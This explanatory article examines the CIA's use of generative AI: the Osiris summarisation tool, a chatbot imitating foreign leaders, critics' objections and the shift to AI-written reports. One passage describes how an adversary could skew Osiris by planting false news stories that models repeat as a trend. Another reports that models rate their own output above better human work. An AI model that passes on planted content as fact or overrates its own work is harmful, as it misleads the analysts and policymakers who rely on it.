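Mulchandani wanted the CIA's analysts to use generative AI without trusting it. At a cybersecurity summit in Washington in September 2023, he advised treating it as a "crazy drunk friend", according to Breaking Defense's *Treat AI as your 'crazy drunk friend,' not like 'peanut butter'* (2023). AI has become far more capable since then, and the CIA has begun to use it to write intelligence reports as well as to summarise the news.

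### The "crazy drunk friend"

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Likely text is often true, but the model can also hallucinate, or present something false as fact. It usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

Mulchandani thought this unpredictability could help experts. He said that after years of specialising, they can suffer from "conceptual blindness" and fail to notice possibilities outside their own field. For example, an analyst who studies a foreign army might see it buying hundreds of refrigerated lorries and assume that it is preparing for a campaign. A language model might suggest that the army is going to distribute vaccines. That may be wrong, but she can consider it quickly, and it gives her something new to check.

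The risk is much greater when an answer has to be exact. In a May 2024 interview with the AP, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024), Mulchandani said he would not "yet" use generative AI for precise mathematics or for designing an aeroplane, because "close enough" was not good enough. He also warned of a "rabbit hole" problem, in which a biased and narrowly focused model would make an expert's blindness worse.

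The comparison is misleading in one way, because most people can tell when a friend is drunk, whereas a language model's false statements are usually as fluent as its true ones. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

Mulchandani also opposed spreading AI evenly over every problem, like "peanut butter". He thought it was excellent at finding patterns in large amounts of data, which is much of what intelligence analysts do. He thought older software based on logical rules suited other problems. An agency might use AI to search a million foreign broadcasts for signs of a new missile, but it would want a fixed rule to decide who may open a secret file. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* likewise describes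 satellite imagery, intercepted communications and open-source material as well suited to AI, because they offer plenty of data and measurable results. Officers have much less data when they judge whether a human source is lying.

### How analysts use Osiris

Osiris, the CIA's tool for open-source material, was the only large language model system the agency had disclosed by May 2024. Mulchandani called it "an absolute home run", though he gave no figures for its accuracy or the time it saved.

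An analyst might be following a strike at a foreign port. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which collects public and commercial material, has gathered local newspapers, broadcasts and social media posts, and AI tools have transcribed and translated them. Osiris, a separate tool, uses several commercial language models to turn them into an annotated summary, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). The analyst can then ask its chatbot follow-up questions, such as which unions have joined the strike. Randy Nixon, who ran the Open Source Enterprise, said before the launch that users would be able to see the original source and that the chatbot's answers would be "also sourced", ExecutiveGov reported.

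Analysts still have to check those sources before relying on the answer. Mulchandani said they must be able to explain "with full certainty" what data they cite and how they reached their conclusions. Ewbank, the former head of the digital directorate, made a similar point after she retired, writing in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) that Osiris "does not produce analytic products". Osiris helps specialists make sense of the material, and the specialists write the assessments.

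Tracing every claim is worthwhile even if the system is usually right, because small error rates add up. If a report makes 200 independent claims, each 98% likely to be correct, four will be wrong on average, and the chance that none is wrong is about 1.8% (0.98^200). The analyst also doesn't know which claims are wrong. For a 90% chance of no errors, each claim would have to be about 99.95% likely to be correct.

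Real errors are often not independent. If a model misreads one article and repeats the mistake in ten places, the claims may seem to confirm one another. Tracing the claims to their sources shows that all ten come from the same article.

Checking citations does not, however, reveal what the summary left out. To find a missing fact, the analyst would have to read the original material, which Osiris is supposed to spare her. She could read a random sample to estimate how often the system misses something important. The CIA does not appear to have published any such test.

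Open-source tools also create a security risk, even though the material in them is unclassified. In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies discovered a breach of an open-source analysis system, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The officials and others who described the breach said the hackers had not reached classified material, but they did not name the system, so it is unclear whether it was Osiris.

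In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress says that analysts' searches can show an adversary what US intelligence is interested in and what it has missed. A chatbot could make this worse, because a question like "could the port strike delay the submarine?" reveals much more than a search for the port's name.

### Why the agency uses several models

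Mulchandani would not tell the AP which companies supplied the CIA's language models. He said the agency was evaluating and using nearly all the leading models, both commercial and open source, and was "not tying our boat" to particular models or vendors. The companies kept overtaking one another with each release, so an agency that committed to one could soon be using an inferior product.

By 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had given the CIA another reason not to depend on a single AI provider. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to ease its restrictions on using its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the White House had ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools. In April Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, according to Government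 Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He did not name Anthropic. President Trump later told national security agencies in a memo to adopt a variety of providers quickly and to seek assurances of uninterrupted access, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

Ellis presented the company as the danger, but the government had shown that it could also take away a supplier. Using several models helps in either case, but it means more work because engineers have to test every new version, and a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

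### The chatbot that imitates foreign leaders

Teams of CIA analysts have long built profiles of foreign leaders from public information and secret reports to help predict what those leaders will do. In the two years before January 2025, the agency developed a chatbot that let analysts talk to virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers. Mulchandani described it to the New York Times as an example of deploying an application in a "cheaper, faster fashion".

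That gives some insight into how the CIA builds software, but not into whether the virtual leaders behave like the real ones. The story, which The Star reprinted, gives no accuracy results, and the CIA does not appear to have published any. The agency could get them by asking the chatbot about decisions the leaders have not yet made, recording its answers and later comparing them with events. It would also need its own analysts' predictions on the same questions for comparison, because if a leader nearly always refuses to negotiate, a chatbot that always predicts a refusal will look accurate without being useful.

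A model trained mainly on a president's speeches may imitate his public persona, which he may have invented. Secret reports could improve the model, but only if someone has learned what he thinks. Ewbank argued that human spies would remain vital because there would always be "secrets held only in the minds of dictators, despots, and terrorists".

The chatbot may be more useful for rehearsal than for prediction. An analyst could test an American proposal on it and find an objection she had not considered, much as Mulchandani hoped people would use the drunk friend. Linda Weissgold, who led the CIA's analysis branch until 2023, thought war-gaming would be a "killer app" for generative AI. In a war game, a plausible response can be valuable even if the real leader would do something else. But an analyst who has talked for an hour with a convincing imitation may find it hard to remember that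 the real leader could act differently.

### Objections in 2024

Several people in the AP's feature were more worried than Mulchandani about generative AI in intelligence work. One was a serving official, John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. He said that nobody could reliably guarantee that a single piece of information had been removed from a large language model. That makes the legal limits on keeping information about Americans hard to enforce. Beieler said it was one reason the agencies were not rushing to adopt the technology.

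Adopting AI slowly limits the damage but does not remove information from a model already trained on it. Engineers can keep sensitive records out of the training data and store them in a separate database that the model can search and officials can delete from. This works for the agency's own files, but not for personal information that a commercial supplier has already used in training. Mulchandani did not say how the CIA dealt with that problem.

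Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, was most concerned about deception. He compared analysis to doing a jigsaw puzzle while someone else steals pieces and adds pieces from another puzzle. He thought language models merely predicted text and did not reason, and were therefore a poor match for rivals skilled at deceiving people. But his article *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in the CIA's journal, accepts that they might do much of the routine updating and summarising that takes up analysts' time.

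A foreign government could distort Osiris's output without breaking into it. If it published fifty false stories on what look like local news sites, the models might present them as a trend, with an accurate citation for each. Using several models would not help much if they all drew on the same stories. Mulchandani's answer was that "the human analyst has primacy", and that people, not machines, weigh the importance of information and judge whoever provided it. This division of labour is reasonable for a few reports from known sources, but much harder to maintain when the AI has condensed thousands of articles into the single page the analyst sees.

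Weissgold objected that nobody could fully explain how a model reached its answer. She did not think a president would ever accept intelligence officers saying "I don't know, the black box just told me so". Traceable sources partly answer this objection because the analyst can show where each fact came from, but they do not explain why the model gave one fact more weight than another. Human experts cannot always explain their instincts either, but a president can question them and learn over time whose judgement to trust.

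William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a research group that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, feared that AI could lead to unlawful surveillance or more civilian deaths in war. He also said military and intelligence agencies had repeatedly promoted "miracle weapons" that disappointed, from the electronic battlefield in Vietnam to the Star Wars missile defence programme of the 1980s.

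Officials replied that they took such concerns seriously and that agencies would use AI in very different ways. The second point, which resembles Mulchandani's remark about peanut butter, is true, but it does not limit surveillance. It also does not answer Hartung's complaint about exaggerated promises. To answer that, the agencies would need to show results.

The feature reports that in 2019 the contractor Rhombus Power used AI, including an early form of generative AI, to study the Chinese fentanyl trade. It found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious business than human analysts had found alone. This suggests that AI can greatly widen a search, although a longer list of suspects may also include more innocent people. Rhombus later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty. A single correct forecast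 is weak evidence, because a forecaster who gives many such warnings will sometimes be right. A better test would be whether about eight in ten of its 80% predictions come true.

### What progress in mathematics does and doesn't show

Mulchandani was right to qualify his claim with "yet", because AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, his example of what it could not be trusted to do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Brown's statement that the models do not reason also looks wrong now. Mulchandani does not appear to have said publicly since leaving the CIA whether he would still describe AI the same way.

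These results do not transfer directly to intelligence. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so if an AI system fails 999 times and succeeds once, the computer can identify the correct proof. An analyst who asks the same system whether a foreign leader will back down could get a thousand plausible answers and have no way to tell which is right.

Answers to some intelligence questions are easier to check than others. A linguist can correct a translation, a new satellite image may confirm that a ship has left port, and events eventually show whether most forecasts were right. But policymakers often have to act before that happens, and some questions, such as why a leader changed his mind, may never get a definite answer. Mulchandani distinguished creative work from work that needs precision, but for current AI it may be more useful to distinguish tasks by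 whether someone can check the answer in time.

The research group Epoch AI has better evidence about this kind of work. Its staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks taken from their own jobs, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. An intelligence agency that chose between them on benchmark scores alone could miss a large difference in practice.

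In Epoch's tasks, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which is perhaps the task closest to open-source intelligence. On research tasks, however, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings, a skill analysts need from a tool that summarises thousands of articles. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking one to check its own report is a poor substitute for an expert. The tasks did not involve secret sources or deliberate deception, and the CIA may have better results from tests it has not published.

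### From summaries to reports

In May 2024 Mulchandani would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks. The following January, Burns said that new tools had helped analysts process secretly acquired information as well as open-source material. By April 2026 the agency had added a fourth part to its AI strategy that directly supports its main missions, including analysis, according to a GovCIO Media & Research report on a talk by Raman, the agency's chief AI officer.

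That month Ellis announced that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement, whereas Government Executive reported only that AI had generated it. The CIA does not appear to have disclosed the report's subject or whether anyone checked it before it went out. It may not have been the kind of assessment Ewbank had in mind, since intelligence officers also use "report" for a plain account of what a source told them.

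Ellis expected the agency to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. He said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and may be the only part that matters to a busy reader. Analysts who start from a machine's conclusion may look for reasons to keep it. They could guard against this by writing their own view before they see the draft.

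Some of the agency's own experts want it to adopt AI faster. The former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warned in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence agencies risked becoming obsolete before they realized it. In his June 2026 speech, Ratcliffe promised to take "smart risks" with new technology but also said that "only people can decide which path to follow". President Trump's memo did not settle how much human involvement the use of AI requires.

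Mulchandani's rule that the analyst comes first is therefore still official policy, but it will be harder to follow as AI writes more. If tracing each of the 200 claims in the imaginary report takes five minutes, checking the whole report takes almost 17 hours. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. If one team produced ten such reports a day, checking them would take about 20 analysts working full time.
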